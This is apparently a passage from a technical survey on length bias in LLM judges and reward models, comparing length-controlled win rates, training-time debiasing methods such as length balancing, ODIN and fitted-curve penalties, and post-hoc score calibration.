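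**The formula for length is right.** The three regressions described so far each measure length differences in a different way. The last column below assumes these differences have a standard deviation of 400 tokens.

| Lengths in tokens | Log ratio (OpenAI) | Relative difference (Arena) | tanh of standardized difference (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
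| 900 and 500 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

The fitted coefficients account for the columns' different scales, but the formulas also produce different rankings of which pairs are most unequal in length. Doubling a 20-token answer is a tiny change under AlpacaEval's formula, but under the other two it is a bigger change than going from 500 tokens to 900.

The effect of length can also vary between models. When Stiennon and colleagues applied their models to news articles, labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. An extra 100 characters was associated with a 0.14-point increase for the human-written summaries and a 1.28-point increase for those of a small feedback-trained model, so a single length coefficient would fit neither set.

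The data must include enough cases where the two models wrote about the same amount, or the regression will have to extrapolate. In the news experiment, the first three sentences of each article averaged 475 characters and a rating of 6.23, while the human-written summaries averaged 314 characters and 5.54. Many texts in both groups had similar lengths, so it is reasonable to estimate how the three sentences would have been rated at 314 characters. The estimate was 5.68, still slightly above the 5.54 for the human-written summaries.

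The same calculation is much less reliable for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model. Its summaries averaged 175 characters and received an average rating of 5.25, which rose by 0.87 points per 100 characters. Extending that line to 314 characters gives 6.46, higher than any system in the experiment scored. But 314 characters is more than four standard deviations above the model's average length, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the rating continuing to rise at the same rate. Stiennon and colleagues concluded only that their models would probably do better if they wrote longer summaries.

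Controlling for length assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both length and preference. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes the answer longer and can also make it better. A regression that includes length but not reasoning will attribute some of the improvement to length, and adjusting for length will then remove it. AlpacaEval's instruction term helps with differences between questions, but not between answers to the same question. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and says it hopes to run randomized trials, in which answer length would be assigned at random. Edited pairs are a small-scale version of such a trial.

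### Matching lengths instead of modelling them

Evaluators can avoid the second and third assumptions by comparing only answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has reference answers in several length ranges. If the tested model writes a long answer, the software compares it with a long reference answer.

The researchers used AdapAlpaca to study Tülu 2, a family of open models released with and without DPO training. At all three sizes, DPO improved the win rate, but the gain was larger on AlpacaEval than on AdapAlpaca. As in OpenAI's 2020 study, preference training produced a real improvement, and extra length made it look bigger.

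Matching responses by length does not show whether length is part of quality. A model that wins by saying more gets no credit for it under either method. Matching also requires good reference answers at every length, and the model that writes them may be better at some lengths than at others.

It takes less work to keep the original answers and drop the pairs whose lengths differ too much. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) compared this filtering with a regression, using AlpacaEval's instructions and three judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The matched subset contained only prompts where the tested model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length.

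Some results held under both methods. All three judges ranked Qwen3-Next-80B above the larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers, so length bias was a likely explanation for its lead, but the model stayed ahead after both corrections.

All three judges initially ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. After length control, the winner depended on the judge and the method. On the matched subset, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both preferred Claude Opus 4.5.

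The two corrections can also rank models differently when everything else is the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the matched subset, but the regression put Flash ahead, 86.3% to 85.4%. When the ranking depends on the correction, the safest conclusion is that the data do not determine which model is better at equal length.

### LLM judges in 2026

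Two studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether LLM judges still have a length bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one. Soumik, using the padded pairs described earlier, found large differences between model families.

The difference can't be due to the choice of judges, because all five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21.

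| Judge | Soumik: net preference for the longer answer | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two columns measure different things. Soumik's figures come from pairs built so that the longer answer was no better. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of 2,391 comparisons with human labels, and correlated the length difference with the verdict. These answers also differ in correctness and detail, which can outweigh length in the verdict. A judge could therefore favour filler when two answers are otherwise equal and still show almost no correlation on MT-Bench.

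The correlations are still surprisingly small: all 21 are closer to zero than the roughly 0.02 that chance alone would typically produce with 2,391 pairs. This is less odd than it would be for 21 independent results, because judges who agree on most verdicts share chance errors. The study also presented each pair in both orders. Anyone repeating the measurement would need the length difference to change sign when the answers swap places. If only the verdict changed sign, the two orders would cancel and push the correlation toward zero whatever the judge's preference.

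Norman and colleagues advise against generalizing their result. They used a single set of judging instructions and turned off the built-in reasoning of seven models.

Soumik's results support that caution, because the judging instructions changed the bias considerably. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's length bias rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. A prompt that also included a grading rubric, with each pair judged in both orders, moved them to +0.28 and +0.14. The same change raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, so a prompt can make a judge both more accurate overall and more favourable to longer responses.

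Soumik used 50 pairs, so the standard error of each figure can be as large as 0.14. The negative values for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore be chance, but the positive values for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these by actual length, so the longer answer was not always the padded one.

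Formatting affected Soumik's judges more than length did in most cases. When the content was the same, the judges preferred Markdown to plain prose by 0.10 (GPT-4o) to 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Length had the larger effect among Chatbot Arena's human voters, so a control designed for human votes may leave out the feature that most affects an LLM judge.

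Neither study covers judges released after April 2026. The bias varies with both the model and the prompt, so it makes sense to test the exact combination in use, with both padded and ordinary pairs.

### Totals and single verdicts

Ayyagari points out that length control corrects a model's overall win rate but doesn't change any individual verdict. In the worked example, a raw win rate of 62% would mean about 499 wins on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, and the controlled rate of 45% would correspond to about 362. The regression estimates that length accounts for the difference of 137 wins, but it doesn't identify which wins were due to length.

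Length control cannot make a judge more consistent, because it corrects the totals and leaves disagreements between individual verdicts in place. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on identical AlpacaEval comparisons with its randomness setting at zero, and pairs of runs disagreed on about 5% of the verdicts on average.

A length-controlled win rate is suitable for ranking models, but not for choosing the best of several responses or labelling training pairs. Those uses depend on each comparison being right, so the correction for length has to apply to the individual scores.

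## Training a reward model that ignores length

A developer who controls a reward model's training can correct length bias in individual scores by changing the training pairs, the network or the loss. The methods below require no extra computation to score a response, because any parts they add are used only during training.

A successful correction can still lower overall accuracy. In most test sets people preferred the longer response more often than not, so a model that ignores length cannot use a cue that helps predict the labels. Accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the shorter response is more informative.

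### Changing the training pairs

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the data on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD.

In length balancing, the developer groups the pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in bins of ten tokens, and deletes pairs until the preferred response is the longer one in half of each bin. If the preferred response is 20 to 29 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 to 29 tokens shorter in 200, the developer deletes 100 of the 300. Afterwards, length alone does not predict the label in any bin.

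Random re-pairing adds pairs instead. It takes a response that people rejected and labels it as preferred over a good response to a different prompt. The reward model then has to learn that an answer should fit its question.

The researchers also trained a reward model on low-confidence pairs only. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a new one on roughly half the data, the pairs whose two responses had received similar scores from the first model. This removed the easy pairs, in which the longer response was usually preferred.

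Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy and then its within-prompt correlation with length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| With random re-pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

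On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between reward and length, but it also lowered the model's accuracy to 52.6%, below the 55.7% from always picking the longer response. Lost data may explain part of the drop, since balancing deletes at least 11% of WebGPT's pairs, but a model that had learned much about content would not have fallen so close to chance.

Balancing the data by length does not guarantee that the reward model will ignore length. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation between length and reward, probably because deleting pairs by length does not remove other features of longer responses, such as more examples or more detail.

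Balancing worked best on Stack. A policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the standard policy and 203 before reinforcement learning. In 57% of comparisons, simulated annotators built from OpenAI models preferred its answers to those of the standard policy.

Random re-pairing was the only change that reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. Singhal and colleagues did not design it to target length. It may have reduced the correlation because rejected responses tend to be shorter than preferred ones, so the shorter text would win more often than not in the added pairs. Its effect on the policies' output length was inconsistent. The average fell from 230 to 139 tokens on WebGPT, stayed at about 256 on Stack, and rose from 94 to 112 on RLCD.

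Changing the data can also overcorrect for length, as it probably did in several of the recent models that Fein and colleagues tested. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes the balancing results as consistent with overcorrection, but without measurements of other features, it cannot rule out that a different bias replaced the length bias.

A developer can also write new pairs instead of deleting existing ones. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) generates counterfactual pairs of two kinds: responses with similar content but different lengths, and responses with similar lengths but different content. Training on both kinds reduced the reward model's length bias and made the policy's answers more concise.

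If the shorter version in a pair with similar content always counts as preferred, the reward model learns to penalize length. If each version counts as preferred half the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, which is the aim. The method also depends on edits that change only length. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider such edits very hard to make and chose a method that does not need them.

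### Adding a part that absorbs length

Another approach keeps all the data and adds a second source of scores during training. If the second source accounts for length, the main one is less likely to learn it, and the developer can discard the second source after training.

Shen and colleagues did this in 2023 with a product of experts, a way of combining models by multiplying their outputs. If each output is a Bradley-Terry strength, multiplying the outputs amounts to adding the scores:

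P(A preferred to B) = σ(main expert's score gap + bias expert's score gap)

Suppose the bias expert scores the longer response 0.8 points higher and the main expert scores both the same. The combined model then gives the longer response a 69% chance of being preferred. The gradient on the main expert is proportional to 0.31 if people preferred the longer response, and to 0.69 in the opposite direction if they preferred the shorter one. When the longer response wins 69 of 100 such pairs, the gradients cancel, since 69 × 0.31 equals 31 × 0.69, and length does not push the main expert's scores in either direction. The product of experts gets this result by weighting pairs instead of deleting them, as balancing does.

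The calculation assumes that the bias expert learns length and nothing else. Shen and colleagues encourage this in three ways. The bias expert is small, with 560 million parameters against 7 billion for the main expert. It has a higher learning rate, which favours simple patterns. They also add random noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, which blurs the meaning of a text but leaves its length intact. They describe the bias expert's learning rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the settings they list make it 1.6 times as high.

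The separation was incomplete. The two experts' accuracies stayed within a point of each other across model sizes, from 56.4% and 57.1% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% and 67.5% at 7.1 billion. Always picking the longer response gets about 58% on a related split of the same data. The smallest bias expert could therefore have relied on length alone, but the largest must have learned something about content, which the method discards along with the length bias.

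The correlation between length and score fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca, reductions of 16 to 24%. The Alpaca policy's responses were 15% shorter than those of a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, and human annotators preferred them 57% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. For LLaMA and BLOOMZ, the responses were only 4% and 1% shorter. A policy trained against the bias expert alone wrote responses almost as long as those of the policy trained against the ordinary reward model, so the bias expert had captured much of the incentive to write at length. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not remove the bias completely.

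*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains one network whose last layer produces a quality score and a length score from the same hidden state. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum of the two scores. After training, only the quality score is used.

Because both scores come from the same hidden state, the ranking loss alone would not determine which of them picks up length. A second loss does so:

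length loss = |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no linear correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third loss, the absolute value of the product w_Q · w_L, pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward perpendicular, so that they use different parts of the hidden state. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both losses, so the researchers also normalize the weight vectors.

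They trained the model from Vicuna-7B on OpenAssistant data. In the test set, people had preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, length loss only | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
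| Two heads, both extra losses | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length nearly disappeared, with almost no loss of accuracy. Two rank correlations, which also detect nonlinear relationships, fell below 0.01. But the full model was still 37 points more accurate when people preferred the longer response than when they preferred the shorter one, compared with a gap of 47.5 points for the ordinary model. The full model also still did worse than chance when people preferred the shorter response.

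Differences in difficulty between the two groups may explain part of this gap. Another possible cause is that the length loss mixes responses to different prompts. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change how its responses compare, so a model can shift scores this way to cancel the correlation with length while still favoring longer responses. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens that score 0 and 1, and another has responses of 500 and 600 tokens that score −0.25 and 0.75. The correlation across all four is zero, but the longer response to each prompt scores one point higher. Chen and colleagues compute the loss separately for preferred and rejected responses, but each group still mixes prompts. A penalty on score differences within pairs would prevent this cancellation.

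In a small human study, eight students compared answers to 60 prompts in each group, with the competing policies matched on average length. They preferred policies trained on the two-head model's quality score to ones trained with an explicit length penalty, most clearly at the longest length tested, 260 tokens.

### Penalizing any dependence on length

*ODIN*'s length loss can miss a nonlinear relationship between score and length. If scores rose steadily up to 100 tokens and then fell at the same rate up to 200, their correlation with length would be zero for responses spread evenly over that range, and the loss would not correct the pattern. Three methods from 2025 use penalties that can detect such a curve.

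**Matching the scores across length bins.** Wang and colleagues start from a strict goal, counterfactual invariance, which means that a response would get the same score at any length. Testing this directly requires rewritten responses, so they enforce a weaker condition that follows from it under their assumptions: scores should be statistically independent of length. They sort responses into length bins and penalize differences between the bins:

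loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the scores and takes the largest difference, so two bins with the same average score but different spreads would still receive a penalty.

A reward model's scores can be independent of length in the data even if the model is not invariant to length. If a model added a point for length, and the long responses happened to be a point worse in content, the scores would look independent of length but the bias would remain. The penalty can also distort a fair model's scores. Suppose people prefer 60% of the long responses and 40% of the short ones for good reasons, and a fair model gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one. The long and short bins then average 0.6 and 0.4, and the penalty pushes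 these averages together even though the difference is justified.

A conditional version of the method avoids the second problem by applying the penalty to preferred and rejected responses separately. In the example, every preferred response scores 1 whatever its length, so there is nothing to penalize. However, this version assumes the labels are correct, so if people preferred some responses only because they were long, it leaves that preference in place.

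The researchers trained Llama 3 8B models on Alpaca data. Both versions produced better policies than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When the reward models ranked 50 responses per prompt, a larger λ moved shorter responses up the ranking. This confirms that the penalty has an effect but does not show which λ makes the model neutral rather than biased toward short answers.

Wang and colleagues' penalty matches distributions across length bins. Li and colleagues describe it as matching preferred responses to rejected ones, which would defeat the purpose of a reward model, and object that matching distributions could collapse the scores of responses that really differ. The objection still applies in a weaker form to the unconditional version of the penalty when long answers are better.

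**Hiding which response is longer.** Li and colleagues' own method, published in December 2025, uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only when the two are independent. The aim is to maximize

information about the preference from the two responses − λ × information about relative length from the predicted preference

The researchers cannot compute either quantity exactly, so they use bounds. The bound for the first is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, they train a small two-layer classifier to predict, from the difference between the two hidden states, whether the preferred response is longer. If this cannot be predicted from the hidden states, it cannot be predicted from a score computed from them either.

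The penalty is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, minus its average log-probability for the labels of all pairs in the batch. If the preferred response is longer in half the pairs, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 produces a penalty of about 1.10, and one that can only guess produces a penalty of 0. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make the classifier's task harder.

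The method assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship between length and score, but its label records only which response is longer, so a difference of 5 tokens counts the same as one of 500. Removing length from the hidden states could also cause problems when a prompt asks for a certain length, but the results show no sign of this. The policy's score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, rose from 72.8 to 78.0.

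On RM-Bench's responses, the correlation between length and score fell by only 12%, from 0.533 to 0.468, though this was the lowest correlation of all the methods the researchers evaluated. Some of the remaining correlation may be justified, since RM-Bench's longer versions also contain more information. On a benchmark of difficult user questions, the trained policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

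Li and colleagues also report that the policy's average over nine ability benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2. About three-quarters of that gain comes from one trivia benchmark, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. The average gain on the other eight was 0.9 points. These results are reasonable evidence that reducing length bias did not harm the policy's abilities, and weaker evidence that it improved them.

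**Fitting the curve.** *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes a method with three stages. The first is ordinary training, which deliberately lets the length bias develop. In the second, a small network f receives only the length of each response and learns to match the reward model's scores as closely as it can, by maximizing

|corr(score, f(length))|

The correlation here is between the score and the network's output, not the length itself, so f can take any shape. In the third stage, the reward model trains on

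Bradley-Terry loss + |corr(score, f(length))|

which it can reduce by making its scores unrelated to the fitted curve. The two networks take turns, eight steps at a time, so f can follow any new length pattern that develops as the reward model changes.

The researchers also trained a two-head model and tested a simple length penalty on the same data, part of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless set. The table gives each model's overall accuracy and its length gap in percentage points.

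| Method | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B gap | Gemma 2 9B accuracy | Gemma 2 9B gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.1% | 23.8 | 66.4% | 33.2 |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 20.8 | 67.3% | 27.6 |
| Two heads | 70.1% | 19.1 | 67.8% | 20.1 |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 7.9 | 67.3% | 2.7 |

The fitted curve reduced the gap far more than the other methods, with almost no change in overall accuracy. On Gemma, accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the shorter response rose from 47.6% to 66.4%. This penalty also mixes prompts, so it has the loophole described above, but the small gaps suggest that the models made little use of it. Even a fair model can have some gap, so a gap of 2.7 points is not necessarily better than one of, say, 8.

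The corrected models also chose shorter answers. When the Gemma model picked the best of eight responses, the average length of its choice fell from 179 tokens to 123. For Qwen, the average fell from 148 to 125 with the fitted-curve model and to 115 with the two-head model. The two-head model had a much larger accuracy gap even though it chose shorter responses, so the length of its choices alone is not enough to judge a reward model.

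### A regularizer that does not mention length

A reward model can encourage long answers even when its loss has no term for length, and a fix may not need such a term either. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied over-optimization in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. An over-optimized reward model keeps improving on its training data while becoming less reliable on new prompts and responses. They trace the problem to the size of the model's hidden states. They found that Bradley-Terry training makes these sizes vary too much, and an unusually large hidden state can produce an extreme score.

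Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization adds a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to add up to zero. This is stricter than requiring a zero average overall. A single extreme score can unbalance its batch, so the penalty discourages extreme scores.

With reward models of 8 billion parameters, the method improved accuracy on RM-Bench's complex tasks by more than 5%. Policies trained against these models wrote 40% less on AlpacaEval, and their win rate rose by 7%. This suggests that outputs grow longer during policy training partly because the reward model is generally unreliable, so the policy moves toward unusual texts that receive extreme scores, and many of these texts are long. But shorter outputs are only indirect evidence that the reward model now gives equal scores to equally good short and long answers.

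### What each method needs

| Method | Extra data | Extra parameters during training | Assumption about length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | None, but deletes pairs | None | Length affects the labels only through the imbalance |
| Random re-pairing | New pairs from existing responses | None | None |
| Counterfactual pairs | New responses | None | Edits change only length or only content |
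| Product of experts | None | A second language model | A small, noisy model learns mainly length |
| Two heads | None | One more output | A straight line |
| Matching length bins | None | None | Scores should be independent of length |
| Hiding relative length | None | A small classifier | Only which response is longer matters |
| Fitted curve | None | A small network | A curve that depends on length alone |
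| Sum-to-zero regularization | None | None | None |

The methods that compute a statistic over a batch also need batches large enough to estimate it. Dividing a batch of 128 responses into ten length bins leaves about 13 in each, so the comparison is noisy.

Most of the published figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because they come from different tests. The two-head model's correlation of −0.03 was measured on OpenAssistant responses, while Li and colleagues' 0.468 was measured on RM-Bench, whose responses differ in length and detail by design. Results for the product of experts vary widely between tests. Shen and colleagues measured correlations of 0.15 to 0.30 for their models, but the method's correlation on RM-Bench must have been higher than 0.468, because Li and colleagues included it among their baselines and found 0.468 to be the lowest value of any method. Singhal and colleagues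 measured correlations differently, across eight responses to the same prompt.

Accuracy gaps also depend on the dataset. The two-head model had a gap of 37 points on OpenAssistant and about 20 on Anthropic's data, but the gaps of the ordinary models it started from differed between datasets too. Percentage reductions in output length are just as hard to compare because they depend on the policy's training method and on how long its answers would otherwise have become.

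Comparisons within one study avoid these problems. The fitted curve beat two heads in one study, and hiding relative length beat the product of experts in another, with each pair of methods tested on the same data. The researchers who proposed the winning method ran each comparison, and neither study included the other's method. For a developer who can retrain, the fitted curve has the best evidence on split accuracy, from one dataset and two base models. Random re-pairing is the easiest to try because it needs no new text and no change to the loss.

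All of these methods require training the reward model. A developer who has only a finished model needs a correction that leaves its weights unchanged. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* proposes adjusting selected neurons while the model runs.

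## Correcting reward scores after training

Someone who has a finished reward model and cannot retrain it can still correct its scores. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token:

corrected score = score − slope × length

Suppose response A scores 3.0 at 400 tokens and response B scores 2.4 at 200. If scores rise with length by 0.5 points per 100 tokens, subtracting that increase leaves A with 1.0 and B with 1.4, so B ranks higher. But half of the increase may reflect real quality, because longer answers often explain more. In that case, the correction should subtract only 0.25 points per 100 tokens, which leaves A with 2.0 and B with 1.9, so A ranks higher. The ranking changes when the correction is 0.3 points per 100 tokens.

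The scores alone are not enough to determine which slope is right, because a plot of score against length shows the total slope but not how much of it is bias. More preference data of the usual kind may not help either. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Each correction below either makes an assumption about how much of the slope is bias or uses extra data to estimate it.

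### One penalty for every model

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* tested a common length penalty on 33 reward models, subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character in a response. This penalty raised the models' RewardBench scores by an average of 2.18 points, more than any of nine other values between 0.0001 and 0.1.

No single length penalty suits every model, because reward models use different scales. Eurus-RM-7B's scores span hundreds of points, so a penalty of a point or two left their correlation with length at 0.31. The penalty moved the correlation for OffsetBias, which had almost no length bias, from −0.04 to −0.30, giving it a preference for short answers. When the researchers put all the models' scores on a common scale before applying the penalty, the average gain rose to 2.75 points.

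*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates the slope from data and also allows for differences between prompts. For each prompt, it takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores and lengths of responses from a reference policy, the model before training. It uses these to standardize the trained model's responses, fits a single line relating score to length across all prompts, and subtracts the part of each score that the line predicts from length. If the reference responses to a prompt average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, a 500-token response is two standard deviations longer than average. With a fitted slope of 0.4, that response loses 0.8 standard deviations of score, and a 300-token response loses nothing.

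### Fitting a curve instead of a line

A straight line fits badly if scores rise steeply up to 100 tokens and then level off. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* therefore uses locally weighted regression, which fits a separate short line around each length. The method treats a score as true quality plus a bias that depends only on length, and estimates the bias as follows:

1. Score a sample of responses and record their lengths. The method needs no preference labels.
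2. For each response, find its neighbours, a chosen fraction of the sample that is closest in length.
3. Give each neighbour the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length and D is the distance to the farthest neighbour. A neighbour halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way has 0.02.
4. Fit a weighted straight line through the neighbours' scores and take its value at the response's own length. This is the typical score for that length.
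5. Measure how far each actual score lies from its typical score, reduce the weight of outliers, and fit again. A response three times as far away as the median keeps 56% of its weight, and one more than six times as far away drops out. The researchers used three of these rounds for the larger samples.
6. Subtract the typical score from the actual score.

If the typical score is 2.8 at 400 tokens and 1.8 at 200, response A is 0.2 above typical and response B is 0.6 above, so B wins by 0.4, as it did with the slope of 0.5. The neighbourhood size made little difference on RewardBench, where fractions from 0.1 to 1.0 all gave average gains between 2.7 and 3.0 points. The calculation takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses.

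### The three tests of the regression

The first test used RewardBench and the same 33 reward models. The researchers' main result, an average gain of 3.11 points, came from subtracting the fixed penalty and then applying the regression. The regression alone gained 2.93 points, and a simpler version that averages scores within a fixed window of lengths gained 2.29. In principle, subtracting the penalty first should add nothing, because a local straight-line fit absorbs any straight-line penalty. The extra 0.18 points probably come from an implementation detail.

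Some of the gain also comes from the benchmark, which favours short answers. Always choosing the shorter response scores 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its Chat Hard category. The researchers tried multiplying the fitted curve by different constants before subtracting it, and the best average result came from 1.4, which overcorrects for length. The ordinary correction made five of the 33 models worse, by about one point at most.

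In the second test, eight reward models with strong length bias ranked 184 language models by their answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. The regression raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's August 2024 rankings for six reward models and lowered it for two. The correlation rose from 0.906 to 0.951 for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, and fell from 0.868 to 0.822 for one based on Qwen2. The correction more consistently reduced the effect of asking for concise or verbose answers. It cut the relative spread in win rates across prompt wordings from 21–38%, depending on the reward model, to 9–12%.

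The third test used the corrected scores in policy training. Two reward models scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a training pair for DPO. With FsfairX's original scores, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.8% on AlpacaEval. The fixed penalty raised this to 50.0%, and the regression raised it to 51.4%. The other three combinations of language model and reward model also improved.

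A length-controlled win rate does not measure the harm done when a correction makes answers too short. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports both length-controlled and raw win rates for a similar experiment. The regression raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations but lowered the raw win rate in three. With Gemma 2 9B and FsfairX, the raw rate fell from 58.6% to 51.3%. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which may favour long answers, so the fall does not prove that the answers got worse.

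### When quality depends on length

The regression assumes that true quality does not depend on length on average. For example, across all pairs of a 400-token and a 200-token response, the longer responses would be no better or worse on average. When this assumption is false, the correction removes real quality differences from the scores along with the bias.

Results on RM-Bench show how large the error can be. The neuron study applied the regression to FsfairX and measured the model's accuracy on the benchmark's easy comparisons, where the correct response is more elaborate, and on its hard comparisons, where the incorrect response is more elaborate.

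| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX with regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM with regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

The correction reversed FsfairX's preference without changing its overall accuracy. The same correction gave GRM, a smaller reward model based on Gemma 2, nearly equal accuracy on the two kinds of comparison. The overall figures don't show either change.

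For such cases, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* provides a constant γ that multiplies the fitted curve before subtraction. A value of 0 leaves the scores unchanged, 1 removes the whole relationship with length, and 0.5 would produce the slope of 0.25 in the opening example. The developer has to choose γ from outside knowledge. For example, a larger γ makes sense if every prompt asks for a brief answer, because brevity is then part of quality.

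In essay marking, removing the effect of length from scores would discard much of the information that predicts human marks. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared language models' essay scores with human marks using quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. A formula based only on essay length, fitted to 100 human-marked essays, reached 0.688. The best single model, adjusted with the same number of essays, reached 0.538. On new essay prompts, a combination of model scores and length averaged 0.74, compared with 0.67 for length alone. The human markers may have had a length bias of their own, but length would still help predict their marks.

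Quality labels, when available, can separate length bias from differences in quality. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, used them this way for a critic, a network that predicts whether a maths solution will turn out to be correct. They froze the critic and used its predictions as rewards. Long solutions were more often wrong, so their lower scores were partly justified. But even among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, length and score had a correlation of −0.43.

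The researchers therefore sorted 512 labelled solutions into ten length groups and estimated the effect of length separately for correct and incorrect ones. Suppose, for example, that correct solutions score 0.9 when short and 0.8 when long, and incorrect ones score 0.2 and 0.1. If 80% of short solutions are correct but only 40% of long ones are, short solutions average 0.76 and long ones 0.38. A regression without correctness labels would treat the whole gap of 0.38 as length bias, although length accounts for only 0.10 of it and correctness for the other 0.28.

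Open-ended writing has no equally clear label, and correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. The method removes all score differences that correlate with length within a group, including those that reflect clarity or completeness.

### Subtracting a verbosity score

Another approach replaces the token count with the reward model's own estimate of verbosity. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, ArmoRM, which predicts 19 ratings for each response, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network uses the prompt to set the weight of each rating in the final score.

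Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and the gating network could not cancel this because its weights cannot be negative. The researchers therefore adjusted each rating first:

adjusted rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating

"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" corrects for length by subtracting a multiple, λ, of the model's verbosity score from each of its other ratings. It uses a separate λ for each rating, chosen so that the adjusted rating has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. It then trains only the gating network, which sets the weight of each rating in the final score. A developer can make the same adjustment to any trained model that scores verbosity separately, but an ordinary reward model has only one output and no separate verbosity score.

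ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the verbosity adjustment, because ArmoRM also added the ratings and the gating network.

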